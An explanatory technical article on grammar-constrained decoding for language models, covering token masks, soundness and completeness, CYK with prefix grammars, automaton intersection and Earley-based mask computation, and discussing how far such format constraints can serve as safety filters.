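# Grammar-constrained decoding and safety filters: what CYK-style and Earley-style checks on language model output can guarantee

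## What a grammar-constrained decoder does

Grammar-constrained decoding makes a language model's output fit a format exactly. A programmer writes the format as a grammar, a finite set of rules that generates every acceptable output and nothing else. While the model produces text, a second program, the grammar engine, blocks any step after which no continuation could make the output fit the grammar. Developers mostly use the technique to get well-formed data and code from models. Because it blocks outputs before they appear, it also resembles a safety filter, which is any mechanism that stops a model's harmful output or actions before they take effect. How closely it resembles one depends on what it guarantees, and that guarantee relies on parsing algorithms, of which CYK and Earley's are the classic general-purpose ones.

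### Sampling one token at a time

A language model emits text in tokens. A token is often several characters long and can be a whole word, the end of a word, a run of spaces, or a string of punctuation such as `):`. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, give vocabulary sizes of 128,000 tokens for Llama-3, 151,000 for the Qwen series and 262,000 for Gemma 3.

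At each step the model takes the text so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, giving a token *v* with logit ℓ(*v*) the probability exp(ℓ(*v*)) / Σ exp(ℓ(*w*)), where the sum runs over all tokens *w*. A sampling routine draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and passes the longer text back to the model. Generation stops when the routine draws the end signal, a special token that stands for no text, or when the output reaches a length limit.

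A constrained decoder adds one operation to this loop, between the logits and the draw. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, write out the ordinary and constrained loops as two short algorithms, and the second adds only the lines that build and apply a mask. The mask is a yes/no list over the vocabulary that marks which tokens may come next. In practice the engine replaces each forbidden token's logit with minus infinity, so softmax gives that token zero probability and the remaining probabilities scale up to sum to one. Suppose the model gives `)` a probability of 50%, `(` 20% and the end signal 30%. If the mask forbids `)`, the draw is between `(` at 40% and the end signal at 60%. The model is unchanged, so it needs no retraining, and the engine needs only access to its logits.

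Willard and Louf illustrate the mask with a format for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, the mask forbids only `A`. If the model draws `.2`, the number already has its decimal point, so the mask must now forbid `.` and `.2` as well, which leaves `42` and `1`. If the model draws `1` instead, the mask stays the same. Because the mask depends on what the model has already written, the engine has to find the right one at every step, and this is nearly all the difficulty of the subject.

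### Grammars and unfinished strings

Decimal numbers are easy to handle because the engine needs to track little more than whether the decimal point has appeared. Program code and nested data are harder because every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket, and the pairs can nest to any depth. A machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot keep track of unlimited nesting.

Context-free grammars can describe such nesting. A context-free grammar (CFG) is a finite set of rewriting rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols, whatever surrounds it. Some symbols are placeholders, called nonterminals, and the rules keep replacing them until none is left. The others, the terminals, make up the final text. One nonterminal is the start symbol. A grammar for brackets needs only three rules, with S as the start symbol:

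- S → ( S )
- S → S S
- S →

The grammar produces `(())()` by starting with S and applying the second rule to get S S. The first rule then turns the left-hand S into ( S ), and the third rule, used twice, replaces the two remaining placeholders with `()`. The language of a grammar G, written L(G), is the set of all finished strings that G can generate this way. For the bracket grammar, L(G) contains every non-empty string of properly balanced brackets. It does not contain the empty string, because no rule removes a placeholder without adding brackets.

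A membership check decides whether a finished string belongs to L(G), and compilers have made such checks for decades. A decoder needs to check whether an unfinished string is a completable prefix, meaning that some continuation turns it into a member of L(G). For example, `(()` is not a member, because every bracket-producing rule adds brackets in pairs and this string has three. It is a completable prefix, though, because one more closing bracket gives `(())`, which is a member. The string `())` is not a completable prefix, because its last bracket needs an opening bracket before it, and a decoder can only add text after it.

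A decoder therefore needs a prefix check, which decides whether an unfinished string is a completable prefix. If it ran a membership check after each bracket instead, it could never begin, since `(` alone is not a member. For the bracket grammar, a string is completable exactly when, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Most useful grammars have no test that simple, so the engine needs a parser that can handle text that breaks off anywhere. In Willard and Louf's Python example, an ordinary parser given `def f` would take `f` to be the complete name of a function, although the model may be partway through writing `foo`.

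The model's tokens do not match the grammar's terminals one to one. A single token may close several brackets at once (Poesia, Polozov and colleagues, 2022, *Synchromesh*), and another may contain the end of one unit and the beginning of the next, so the engine has to check the whole token. Li and colleagues define a token *v* as valid after the output *x* if some string *y* exists such that *xvy* is in the language. The end signal is valid only if *x* is already in the language, since nothing can come after it. The table applies both rules to the bracket grammar, with a toy vocabulary of four tokens and the end signal.

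| Output so far | Member of L(G)? | `(` | `)` | `))` | `)(` | End signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| `(` | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| `((` | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `(()` | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| `(())` | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |

A mask is sound if it never lets the output leave the set of completable prefixes, and complete if it never forbids a token that keeps the output completable. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a mask that forbids every token is sound and one that permits every token is complete. Bouayad (2026), in *Weave of Formal Thought*, describes a decoder for programming languages that is meant to have both properties, and argues that existing engines only approximate this. According to Li and colleagues, an engine called SynCode saves time by examining only the first two terminals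 that a token could contain, but this admits some invalid tokens, so its mask is unsound. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, found the opposite fault in existing implementations, which masked tokens that they should have allowed. They call these faults "soundness bugs", though under the definitions above they are failures of completeness.

### The guarantee and its limits

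Suppose that L(G) has at least one member, that the mask is sound, and that the engine permits the end signal only when the output is a member of L(G). Then every output that ends is in L(G). The proof, which follows the one by Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, takes three lines:

1. Before the first token the output is the empty string, which is a completable prefix because any member of L(G) completes it.
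2. Every token that the decoder emits keeps the output a completable prefix.
3. The decoder emits the end signal only when the output is a member of L(G), so an output that has ended is a member.

The rule about the end signal is enough to guarantee that any finished output belongs to the language. The prefix check prevents dead ends. Without it, a decoder could open with `)` and then never reach a point where it was allowed to stop. If the output so far can always be completed, and the vocabulary has a token for each individual character, then the decoder always has at least one permitted move.

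The proof does not depend on the model. Even if the model is badly trained or an attacker has steered it with a malicious prompt, every output that terminates is still in L(G). Few other methods of controlling language models offer this kind of guarantee, and it is a large part of the technique's appeal for safety.

The guarantee does not ensure that the output ends. Under the bracket grammar, a model could emit `(` at every step, and the mask would always allow it because each new string would be a completable prefix. A length limit would eventually cut the output off, leaving a string that is not in L(G). OpenAI's *Structured outputs* documentation says that a response that reaches the token limit may fail to match the required format.

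The guarantee also doesn't cover what the output means. Willard and Louf prompted GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for the year of Noam Chomsky's birth. Without constraints, it produced rambling text about a birth near Paris in about 1895. When they restricted the output to 19 followed by two more digits, it produced 1952, which has the right form but is 24 years too late, since Chomsky was born in 1928.

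Poesia and colleagues measured the same gap. They had GPT-3 write chart specifications in a language called Vega-Lite, with and without constrained decoding. The constraints raised the share of valid specifications from 67% to 100%, but the share that matched the reference answer rose only from 20% to 25%. Their checks were also stricter than a grammar's, since they took account of the data behind each chart. Today's models are far more accurate than GPT-3, but that improvement comes from the models, not from the constraints. A grammar that accepts a correct chart also accepts many incorrect ones, and the mask cannot distinguish between them.

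### From formats to filters

The technique in its present form is only a few years old. Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021), in *PICARD*, used an incremental parser to reject inadmissible tokens while a model translated questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. A year later Poesia and colleagues described a general "completion engine", which takes a partial program and returns every token that could extend it towards a correct one. In 2023 Willard and Louf released Outlines, a software library that works out in advance which tokens fit each state of a format. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) argued that grammars are a general tool and gave examples for 14 language-processing tasks. At the time, researchers could not apply the method to commercial models because the companies did not give outsiders access to the token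 probabilities.

Anthropic and OpenAI now run grammar-constrained decoding themselves. Customers can supply a JSON schema, which describes the fields that a piece of structured data must contain, and the companies hold the model's output to it. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* extends this to the inputs of tools, the outside functions that a model can call. Open engines such as Outlines, Guidance and XGrammar, all listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), do similar work for models that people run on their own machines. OpenAI first converts each schema into a context-free grammar, according to an explanation from the company's Ted Sanders that the software developer Willison quoted in 2024.

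A grammar that keeps a model from writing malformed data may also keep it from writing or doing some harmful things. Park and colleagues mention that a grammar can restrict a model to programs that use only a specific set of function names. If that set omits the function that deletes files, no program the model writes will call it, at least not by name.

In other cases, a grammar seems to guarantee much less. An example in Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation has the model extract a sales enquiry from an email. The grammar can force the `demo_requested` field to be true or false, but it can't check whether the sender asked for a demonstration. The `name` field accepts any string. In a free-text field like this, the model can write a person's name, an insult or instructions for making a weapon, and the grammar accepts all three.

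A grammar can constrain properties of a string, but harm usually depends on what the string means to a reader or what it does when a computer runs it. How far string properties can stand in for harmlessness is an open question. The word "safety" can confuse the issue because it has two meanings. In everyday use, a safe output is a harmless one, while in formal verification, a safety property is one for which every violation appears in some finite prefix that no continuation can repair, such as the extra closing bracket in `())`.

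## How CYK decides membership, and how it is adapted to unfinished text

CYK is a general algorithm for the membership check. It starts with single characters and works up to longer stretches of text until it reaches the whole string. CYK, also written CKY, is named after John Cocke, Daniel Younger and Tadao Kasami, who rediscovered a method that Itiroo Sakai had published in 1961. A constrained decoder needs the prefix check instead. CYK can perform that check if the grammar is changed, with no change to the algorithm.

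### Chomsky normal form

The standard version of CYK works only on grammars in Chomsky normal form, where every rule replaces a nonterminal with either two nonterminals or one terminal. (The start symbol may also have a rule that produces the empty string.) Any stretch of two or more characters must therefore be built from two shorter, adjacent stretches, so the algorithm only has to find where to split it.

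The bracket grammar of the previous section has the rules S → `(` S `)`, S → S S and S → `()`. Only S → S S already has the right form. To convert the other two, let L stand for an opening bracket and R for a closing one. The rule S → `()` becomes S → L R. The rule S → `(` S `)` becomes S → L S R, which is one symbol too long, so a further nonterminal, T, takes over the last two symbols. That gives six rules:

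- S → S S
- S → L R
- S → L T
- T → S R
- L → `(`
- R → `)`

T generates a balanced string followed by one surplus closing bracket. The new grammar generates exactly the same strings as the old one.

Every context-free grammar has an equivalent in Chomsky normal form, but the equivalent can be much larger. In *Prefix Parsing is Just Parsing*, Pasti, Opedal and colleagues (2026) convert a grammar in four steps. They split long rules, remove rules that produce nothing, remove rules that replace one nonterminal with another, and give each terminal its own nonterminal. Splitting long rules first limits how much the grammar grows. If the empty rules were removed first, a rule with ten symbols, any of which may be empty, could turn into up to 1,024 rules, one for each combination of symbols present. Even with this ordering, the third step in the worst case multiplies the size of the grammar by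 the number of nonterminals.

### Filling the chart

Number the places between characters, so that in `(())` the first bracket lies between positions 0 and 1 and the last between 3 and 4. For every start *i* and later end *j*, CYK works out the set C[*i*, *j*] of all nonterminals that can generate the text between them. Two rules fill these sets:

- X belongs to C[*i*, *i*+1] if the grammar has a rule X → *a*, where *a* is the character between *i* and *i*+1.
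- X belongs to C[*i*, *j*] if the grammar has a rule X → Y Z and there is a split point *k* between *i* and *j* such that Y belongs to C[*i*, *k*] and Z belongs to C[*k*, *j*].

The table of these sets is the chart. CYK fills the cells for short stretches first, so both halves of a longer stretch are ready when it needs them, and it analyses each stretch only once, however many longer stretches contain it. A string of length *n* is in L(G) exactly when the top cell, C[0, *n*], contains S. The chart for `(())` looks like this:

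| | End 1 | End 2 | End 3 | End 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start 0 | L | empty | empty | S |
| Start 1 | | L | S | T |
| Start 2 | | | R | empty |
| Start 3 | | | | R |

The diagonal holds the four single brackets. Of the two-character stretches, only the middle one, `()`, matches a rule, and S → L R puts S in C[1, 3]. The three-character stretch `())`, between 1 and 4, splits at 3 into S and R, so T → S R puts T in its cell. For `(()`, between 0 and 3, the split at 1 gives L and S, which no rule produces, and the split at 2 fails because nothing generates `((`, so the cell stays empty. The whole string splits at 1 into L and T, so S → L T puts S in the top cell, which makes the string a member.

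Suppose a model has written only `(()`. Its chart is the first three columns of the table, and the top cell, C[0, 3], is empty. This correctly shows that `(()` is not in the language, but it gives a decoder no reason to block the last bracket, since `(()` is a completable prefix.

An empty top cell gives no indication of whether a string can be completed. The top cells for `((` and `))` are both empty, but only `((` can be completed. A string that cannot be completed can even have more in its top cell than one that can, since the top cell for `())` contains T.

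In *Constrained Decoding for Fill-in-the-Middle Code Language Models*, Melcer, Fulton and colleagues (2024) use the term "checked unconstrained generation" for running a language's ordinary parser again after each new character. This check can only determine whether the model may stop at that point. It cannot reject a bad character early, so a model can keep writing long after its output has become impossible to complete.

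### A grammar that generates prefixes

Pasti and colleagues solve the problem by rewriting the grammar and keeping the parser unchanged. From a grammar G they build a prefix grammar, which generates exactly the prefixes of the strings in L(G). An ordinary membership check with the prefix grammar then determines whether a string is a prefix of some string in L(G).

For each nonterminal X the construction adds a new one, X′, which generates every non-empty beginning of a string that X can generate, including the whole string. Take a rule X → Y Z. A text that follows this rule can break off in one of two places, and each gets a new rule:

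- X′ → Y′, for a text that breaks off somewhere in Y's part, before Z has contributed anything.
- X′ → Y Z′, for a text in which Y's part is finished and Z's part has begun.

A rule X → *a* gives X′ → *a*, because a single character cannot be split. A new start symbol P has the rules P → S′ and P → ε. The second rule is needed because a decoder starts with the empty string, ε.

The rule X′ → Y′ omits Z, which is valid only if Z can generate at least one finite string. Otherwise, the text could never be completed. For example, a grammar of commands might contain the rule Command → Delete Target, and a programmer who wants to ban deletions might remove every rule for Target but forget this one. No finished output could then contain a deletion. Without the condition, however, the prefix grammar would still include Command′ → Delete′, so the decoder could write `delete` and then have no permitted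 next step. The condition excludes that prefix rule, so the decoder cannot write `delete` unless some other rule allows it.

To find the nonterminals that can generate a string, the construction first marks those that have a rule containing only terminals. It then marks those that have a rule containing only terminals and marked nonterminals, and repeats this step until it finds no more. Pasti and colleagues handle a more general case, in which each rule has a weight such as a probability. They multiply the weight of a new rule by the total weight of everything that the omitted symbols can generate, so the new rule has a weight of zero if any omitted symbol cannot generate a string.

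In the bracket grammar every nonterminal can generate something, so all the new rules are allowed. Apart from duplicates, and from S′ → S′, which changes nothing, they are:

- S′ → S S′, S′ → L′, S′ → L R′ and S′ → L T′
- T′ → S′ and T′ → S R′
- L′ → `(` and R′ → `)`

The prefix `(()` now has a derivation:

1. P becomes S′.
2. S′ becomes L T′, and L becomes the first `(`.
3. T′ becomes S′. This step leaves out the R in T → S R, which is the closing bracket that the text still lacks.
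4. S′ becomes L R′, which gives `()`.

CYK finds the same result in its chart. The table below shows the chart for `(()` under the prefix grammar. Each cell includes the results of the one-symbol rules, so S′ and T′ appear wherever L′ does. The table omits P, which belongs in every cell that contains S′.

| | End 1 | End 2 | End 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start 0 | L, L′, S′, T′ | S′, T′ | S′, T′ |
| Start 1 | | L, L′, S′, T′ | S, S′, T′ |
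| Start 2 | | | R, R′ |

The top cell was empty before and now contains S′, so the prefix check succeeds. The other cells in the top row contain S′ because `(` and `((` can be completed too.

If the first character is `)`, the only cell contains R and R′. It can't contain S′, because every rule for S′ begins with S, L or L′, and all three can only begin with `(`. The decoder therefore blocks `)` as a first character. The string `())` also fails, because its top cell contains T and T′ but not S′.

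The construction is correct because the two new rules cover every place a non-empty prefix can end. If Y generates *y* and Z generates *z*, a non-empty prefix of *yz* either ends within *y* or exactly at its end, which the first rule covers, or extends into *z*, which the second covers. Pasti and colleagues prove this by induction on the height of the derivation, applying the same argument inside Y or Z until they reach a single character.

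### How much larger the grammar becomes

The size of a rule is one plus the number of symbols on its right-hand side, and the size of a grammar, |G|, is the sum of the sizes of its rules. If no rule has more than two symbols on the right, the prefix grammar has a size of at most (8/3)|G| + 3. The factor of 8/3 comes from the two-symbol rules, because each has size 3 and adds one rule of size 2 and another of size 3, for a total of 8. The two rules of P add the remaining 3. The bracket grammar grows from 16 to 43, counting duplicates, against a bound of about 45.7.

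This bound is too optimistic for CYK. Rules such as X′ → Y′ are not in Chomsky normal form, so the prefix grammar needs another conversion, and the step that removes one-symbol rules can greatly enlarge it. Pasti and colleagues measured this growth on an English grammar drawn from 500 sentences of the *Wall Street Journal*. The original grammar had a size of 12,573, which rose to 73,241 after conversion for ordinary CYK. The converted prefix grammar had a size of 235,459, 3.2 times that of the converted ordinary grammar. With a grammar from 5,000 sentences, their machine ran out of memory during the conversion. Earley's parser needs less preparation and could handle that grammar. Its prefix parsing took roughly 2.9 times as long as its ordinary parsing.

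Jelinek and Lafferty published a special algorithm for the prefix problem in 1991, for grammars whose rules have probabilities. It computes the probability that a string drawn at random from the grammar will begin with a given sequence of words. Stolcke (1993), in *An Efficient Probabilistic Context-Free Parsing Algorithm that Computes Prefix Probabilities*, describes their method as similar to the CYK calculations but not a direct extension of them, and presents his own based on Earley's parser. If every rule has a probability above zero, these algorithms also decide whether a prefix can be completed, because it can be exactly when its prefix probability is above zero. Nowak and Cotterell later sped up the CYK-style method in *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Prefix Probabilities* (2023), which fills an ordinary CYK chart and then combines its entries with a table computed in advance from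 the grammar.

The prefix grammar works with any correct parser, so an engineer with a fast parser, perhaps one written for graphics processors, can use the new grammar without changing the parser's code. The basic idea is older than the 2026 paper, which cites university lecture notes from 2022 that include the construction as an exercise. Pasti and colleagues add a weighted version, bounds on the computation it requires, and a way to get the answer for every possible next symbol at once.

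### Every next symbol in one pass

Building a mask requires checking every possible next symbol. Appending each symbol to the text and parsing the result from scratch takes one full parse per symbol. CYK can avoid much of this repetition because a new symbol adds one column to the chart and leaves the earlier columns unchanged. The parser can keep those columns and compute only the new one, separately for each candidate symbol.

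Pasti and colleagues remove this last repetition by giving each possible next symbol *a* a variable θ*ₐ* and parsing the text followed by all the candidates at once. The result is the sum of π*ₐ*θ*ₐ* over all symbols, where π*ₐ* is the weight of the text followed by *a* under the prefix grammar. The derivative of this sum with respect to θ*ₐ* is π*ₐ*, so reverse-mode differentiation, the method used to compute gradients in neural network training, gives all these weights in one backward pass.

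In the yes/no case, the backward pass starts from the goal and works out what the next character would have to be, without using calculus. Suppose the text so far is `(()` and the unknown fourth character lies between positions 3 and 4.

1. The goal is S′ between 0 and 4.
2. L already covers 0 to 1. By the rule S′ → L T′, it would be enough to have T′ between 1 and 4.
3. S already covers 1 to 3. By the rule T′ → S R′, it would be enough to have R′ between 3 and 4. R′ generates `)`, so the mask permits a closing bracket.
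4. By the rule T′ → S′, it would also be enough to have S′ between 1 and 4. Since S covers 1 to 3, the rule S′ → S S′ leaves S′ to be found between 3 and 4. S′ can generate a single `(`, so the mask permits an opening bracket too.

If the text so far is `(())`, the same procedure leaves only S′ for the next character, so the mask permits `(` and forbids `)`. The end signal can be treated as one more symbol by adding a rule that defines a complete output as an S followed by the end signal. This rule adds only 3 to the size of the original grammar. On the large *Wall Street Journal* grammar, with Earley's parser, finding the answers for all next symbols took about 1.2 times as long as checking the prefix alone.

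These answers cover the grammar's terminals, not the model's tokens. The engine still has to check each longer token against the grammar character by character, or find a way to share that work among tokens.

### From positions in a string to states of a machine

The two rules that fill the chart require only a set of points with characters leading from one point to another. The points do not have to lie in a row, so the rules can check a whole set of strings at once.

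A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and arrows between them, each labelled with a character. It has one start state and one or more accepting states, and it accepts a string if the string's characters lead from the start state to an accepting state. The set of strings it accepts is a regular language. The decimal numbers in the previous section form a regular language, and so does any single string. The automaton for a single string is a chain with one state for each position, and CYK's ordinary chart is a chart over these states.

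For a general automaton, let C[*p*, *q*] contain X if X can generate some string that leads from state *p* to state *q*. The rules hardly change:

- If the grammar has a rule X → *a* and an arrow labelled *a* leads from *p* to *q*, then X belongs to C[*p*, *q*].
- If the grammar has a rule X → Y Z, and some state *r* exists with Y in C[*p*, *r*] and Z in C[*r*, *q*], then X belongs to C[*p*, *q*].

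Since arrows can form loops, the algorithm applies the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears, rather than working from short stretches to long ones. It must eventually stop because there are only finitely many combinations of two states and a nonterminal. L(G) and the regular language have a string in common exactly when S is then in C[*p*, *q*] for the start state *p* and some accepting state *q*. The work is roughly proportional to |G| times the cube of the number of states.

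The prefix check is one example. To test `(()`, take a chain of states 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the three brackets, make state 3 the accepting state, and give it two arrows back to itself, one for `(` and one for `)`. This automaton accepts every string that begins with `(()`. The chart is built with the original grammar, without any primed symbols:

1. The loops on state 3 put L and R in C[3, 3].
2. S belongs to C[1, 3], as in the ordinary chart.
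3. With S in C[1, 3] and R in C[3, 3], the rule T → S R puts T in C[1, 3].
4. With L in C[0, 1] and T in C[1, 3], the rule S → L T puts S in C[0, 3].

State 0 is the start and state 3 is accepting, so some member of L(G) begins with `(()`. The R in C[3, 3] stands for the missing closing bracket, which the loop on state 3 supplies.

The underlying result is the Bar-Hillel construction, which Bar-Hillel, Perles and Shamir published in 1961. It builds a context-free grammar for the strings common to a context-free language and a regular language, which proves that those strings always form a context-free language. The new grammar has one nonterminal (*p*, X, *q*) for each possible entry in the chart. The original construction could not handle automata with arrows that read no character. *On the Intersection of Context-Free and Regular Languages* (Pasti, Opedal and colleagues, 2022) extended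 it to those automata while keeping the size of the resulting grammar in the same order of magnitude.

Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, give a full proof that (*p*, X, *q*) generates exactly the strings that X generates and that lead from *p* to *q*. The important step concerns a rule X → Y Z. The automaton's state *r* after reading Y's part of the string isn't known in advance, but the construction includes a rule for every possible *r*, so it always includes the right one. They also allow one-symbol and empty rules in the grammar, which avoids the most demanding steps of the conversion to Chomsky normal form.

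Pasti and colleagues first derived the prefix grammar by the same kind of construction, combining a grammar with a machine that reads a complete string and outputs a prefix of it. The machine copies characters in its first state and erases them in its second, which it never leaves. A nonterminal X remains X if the machine copies all its text, becomes X′ if the machine switches from copying to erasing within its text, and is one of the omitted symbols if the machine erases all its text. Building the prefix grammar therefore does in advance, for all strings, part of the work that the looping automaton does for one string at a time.

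The regular language could be a set of strings that a policy forbids instead of one derived from a model's partial output. An empty intersection would then prove that the grammar permits none of the forbidden strings.

### Text with gaps

In fill-in-the-middle tasks, a model inserts code between existing lines, so its output must fit the code after it as well as the code before it. The automaton for this task has a chain of states for the text before the gap, a looping state for the gap, and another chain for the text after it. Mündler and colleagues allow any number of gaps. For example, `int □() { □ 2; }` has two gaps, marked by squares, and one valid completion is `int main() {return 2;}`. The prefix check is the case with a single gap at the end. Melcer and colleagues had already handled one gap in Python code by running Earley's algorithm over the states of an automaton.

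Gaps make it harder to divide the text into words and numbers. If `123` comes before a gap and `789` comes after it, the final text might contain two separate numbers, or the model might fill the gap with `456` and produce the single number `123456789`. The checker has to consider both possibilities.

The same method works for diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of blanks and fill them in any order. When the model proposes a token for a blank, the checker builds the automaton for the text with that token in place and rejects the token if the intersection with the grammar is empty. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) gives the example of a model that proposes `)` for the second blank after `for (`. The automaton accepts every string consisting of `for (`, exactly one token, `)`, and then anything. The proposal is valid only if the grammar allows such a string.

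Mündler and colleagues usually let a gap be of any length, which simplifies the automaton. However, the checker may then accept a token that could lead to a valid program only if the model had more blanks left than it does, so the check is not quite sound in the sense used in the previous section.

*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) addresses another difficulty, which is that diffusion models often fill several blanks in one step and choose each token independently. Suppose the output must be a two-character number. Both `1.` and `.1` are valid, so a point is acceptable in either position, but a model that chooses a point for both writes `..`. Checking each position separately does not prevent this. The paper's algorithm guarantees a valid result by drawing all the tokens jointly from the combinations that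 the format allows. It works only for formats that a finite automaton can describe, so it cannot handle unlimited nesting.

They also criticise the grammar-based methods for proposing tokens and rejecting the bad ones, because no fixed number of attempts is certain to produce a valid output. Mündler and colleagues partly solve this by recording which rule put each symbol in the chart, so that the algorithm can trace the rules back from S and read off a complete valid string. They use this method when the model has had 100 proposals rejected or has reached the limit of 256 tokens. It could also complete an ordinary left-to-right output that would otherwise break off at a length limit. However, the text that fills the gaps then comes from a search through the grammar, not from the model.

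Their results show that this text may do little to help a program pass its tests. They removed three pieces from each C++ program in a set and had DeepSeek Coder 33B, an open model for code, fill the gaps. Without constraints, 36.4% of the programs were syntactically correct. Rejecting invalid tokens raised this to 67.8%, and completing the failed outputs from the grammar raised it to 93.5%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 12.6% to 14.3% and then to 15.4%.

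## How an Earley parser produces the list of allowed tokens

An Earley parser reads text from left to right. After each character, it has a list of every grammar rule that could be in progress, and the list shows which characters may come next. Jay Earley introduced the algorithm in 1968. Like CYK, it handles every context-free grammar, but it doesn't need the grammar to be in a normal form, so the bracket grammar can keep its original three rules: S → `(` S `)`, S → S S and S → `()`.

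### Items and operations

The parser's chart has one set of items for each position in the text. An item consists of a rule, a dot marking how much of the rule's right-hand side the parser has matched, and the position where the rule began. The item A → α • β with start *o*, in set *k*, means that α generates the text between *o* and *k* and that β has yet to appear. For example, after a single opening bracket, set 1 contains S → `(` • S `)` with start 0. The parser has matched the opening bracket, and a balanced string and a closing bracket must follow to complete the rule.

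Three operations fill the sets. Hua, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks*, state them as formal rules:

- Predict applies when the symbol after the dot is a nonterminal. It adds every rule for that nonterminal to the same set, with the dot at the front and the current position as the start.
- Scan applies when the symbol after the dot is a terminal. If the next character of the text matches, scan copies the item into the next set and moves the dot past the terminal.
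- Complete applies when the dot has reached the end of a rule. It goes back to the set where that rule began, finds the items that have the rule's nonterminal after the dot, and copies them into the current set with the dot moved past it. The copies keep their own start positions.

The parser begins with the item Start → • S in set 0, where Start is an extra symbol, and repeats the operations until they add nothing new. The text is in L(G) exactly when the last set contains Start → S • with start position 0.

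The table shows the run on `(()`. The number after each item is its start position.

| Set | Text so far | Scan adds | Complete adds | Predict adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (empty) | nothing | nothing | `S → • ( S )`, 0; `S → • S S`, 0; `S → • ( )`, 0 |
| 1 | `(` | `S → ( • S )`, 0; `S → ( • )`, 0 | nothing | the same three rules, start 1 |
| 2 | `((` | `S → ( • S )`, 1; `S → ( • )`, 1 | nothing | the same three rules, start 2 |
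| 3 | `(()` | `S → ( ) •`, 1 | `S → ( S • )`, 0; `S → S • S`, 1 | the same three rules, start 3 |

The last row uses all three operations. Scanning the closing bracket finishes a rule for S that began at position 1. Complete then takes the two items in set 1 that have S after the dot and moves the dot past S in both. One of them now has a second S after its dot, so predict adds the three rules for S again.

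The characters that may come next are those that follow the dots in set 3. `S → ( S • )` has a closing bracket after its dot, and two of the predicted items have an opening bracket after theirs, so either bracket may come next. Set 3 does not contain `Start → S •`, so the output cannot end here.

### Why the last set is enough

Melcer and colleagues use this property to get the allowed symbols directly from the chart. It holds because every item was added through a chain of items that leads back to Start. For example, writing `()` would complete the item `S → • ( )` with start 3, and then `S → S • S` with start 1. That would supply the S missing from `S → ( • S )` with start 0, and one more closing bracket would complete the string `(()())`. The same reasoning gives a completion for any item, provided that every nonterminal can generate at least one finite string.

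The proviso matters when someone restricts a grammar by deleting rules, as in the earlier example of the leftover rule Command → Delete Target. Predict would add that rule, and the decoder could write `delete` and then get stuck. Hua and colleagues therefore run the parser only on rules whose symbols can all generate text. *GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026), an engine for database queries that deletes rules to match each user's permissions, requires this clean-up after every deletion. Rules that cannot be reached from Start are harmless because predict never adds them.

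Rules that produce nothing also need care because they begin and end in the same set, so the complete step may run before the set contains every item that needs the rule's nonterminal. Earley's original algorithm could miss those items, which would make the parser forbid valid tokens. Keeping an index of finished symbols, as Hua and colleagues do, solves this because the parser can check each new item against symbols that have already finished.

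Earley parsing suits generation because each new character adds one set to the chart and leaves the earlier sets unchanged. The decoder can keep the chart from one token to the next, and it can test a character by building a trial set and then discarding it.

The parser can keep its chart after some changes to the grammar. Hua and colleagues consider programs that declare new names as the model writes them, each of which adds a rule. A new rule can only add items, so their system inserts it into each existing set where its nonterminal follows a dot and works out the consequences from there, without parsing the text again. Deleting a rule is harder because the parser would have to track which items depended on it. Their system does not support deletion, so it cannot withdraw a permission partway through an output.

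### From characters to tokens

The last set gives the allowed next characters, but the decoder needs a mask over tokens. Suppose the vocabulary contains six tokens and the end signal, and the output so far is `(()`.

| Token | Output would become | Shortest way to complete it | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(()(` | add `))` | yes |
| `)` | `(())` | already complete | yes |
| `()` | `(()()` | add `)` | yes |
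| `((` | `(()((` | add `)))` | yes |
| `)(` | `(())(` | add `)` | yes |
| `))` | `(()))` | none | no |
| End signal | `(()` | not allowed to continue | no |

The parser tests tokens that begin with a closing bracket by scanning that bracket into a trial set 4. This finishes the outer pair, which began at position 0, so the complete step adds `Start → S •` and `S → S • S`, and the predict step adds the three rules for S. The only character after any dot in set 4 is an opening bracket, so the token `)(` passes and `))` fails.

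The list of allowed characters is not enough to decide whether the token `))` is valid. The next character may be either bracket after both `(` and `((`, but `))` is valid only after `((`, because two pairs are open there. Arjmandi proves more generally that if a token finishes one grammar symbol and runs on into the next, its validity depends on the parser's history as well as on the symbols the parser currently allows.

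An engine can avoid repeating work on tokens with the same beginning by arranging the vocabulary as a trie, a tree in which each branch adds one character. The tokens `)`, `)(` and `))` then share their first step, and scanning all six tokens takes six steps instead of ten. If a beginning fails, every token that extends it fails too, so rejecting `))` also rules out tokens such as `)))` and `));`. Hua and colleagues let every branch read the same chart but store its additions separately, so trying one token doesn't affect the result for another. They work in bytes, the units in which computers store text, rather than characters.

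### Grammars that use a lexer

In the bracket grammar, each terminal is a single character. Grammars for programming languages usually have larger terminals, such as keywords, names and numbers. A separate program called a lexer uses a pattern for each terminal to group characters into terminals, which it passes to the parser. This keeps the grammar short, but the model's tokens do not match these larger terminals either. For example, the tokens `sel` and `ect` together spell the single SQL keyword `select`.

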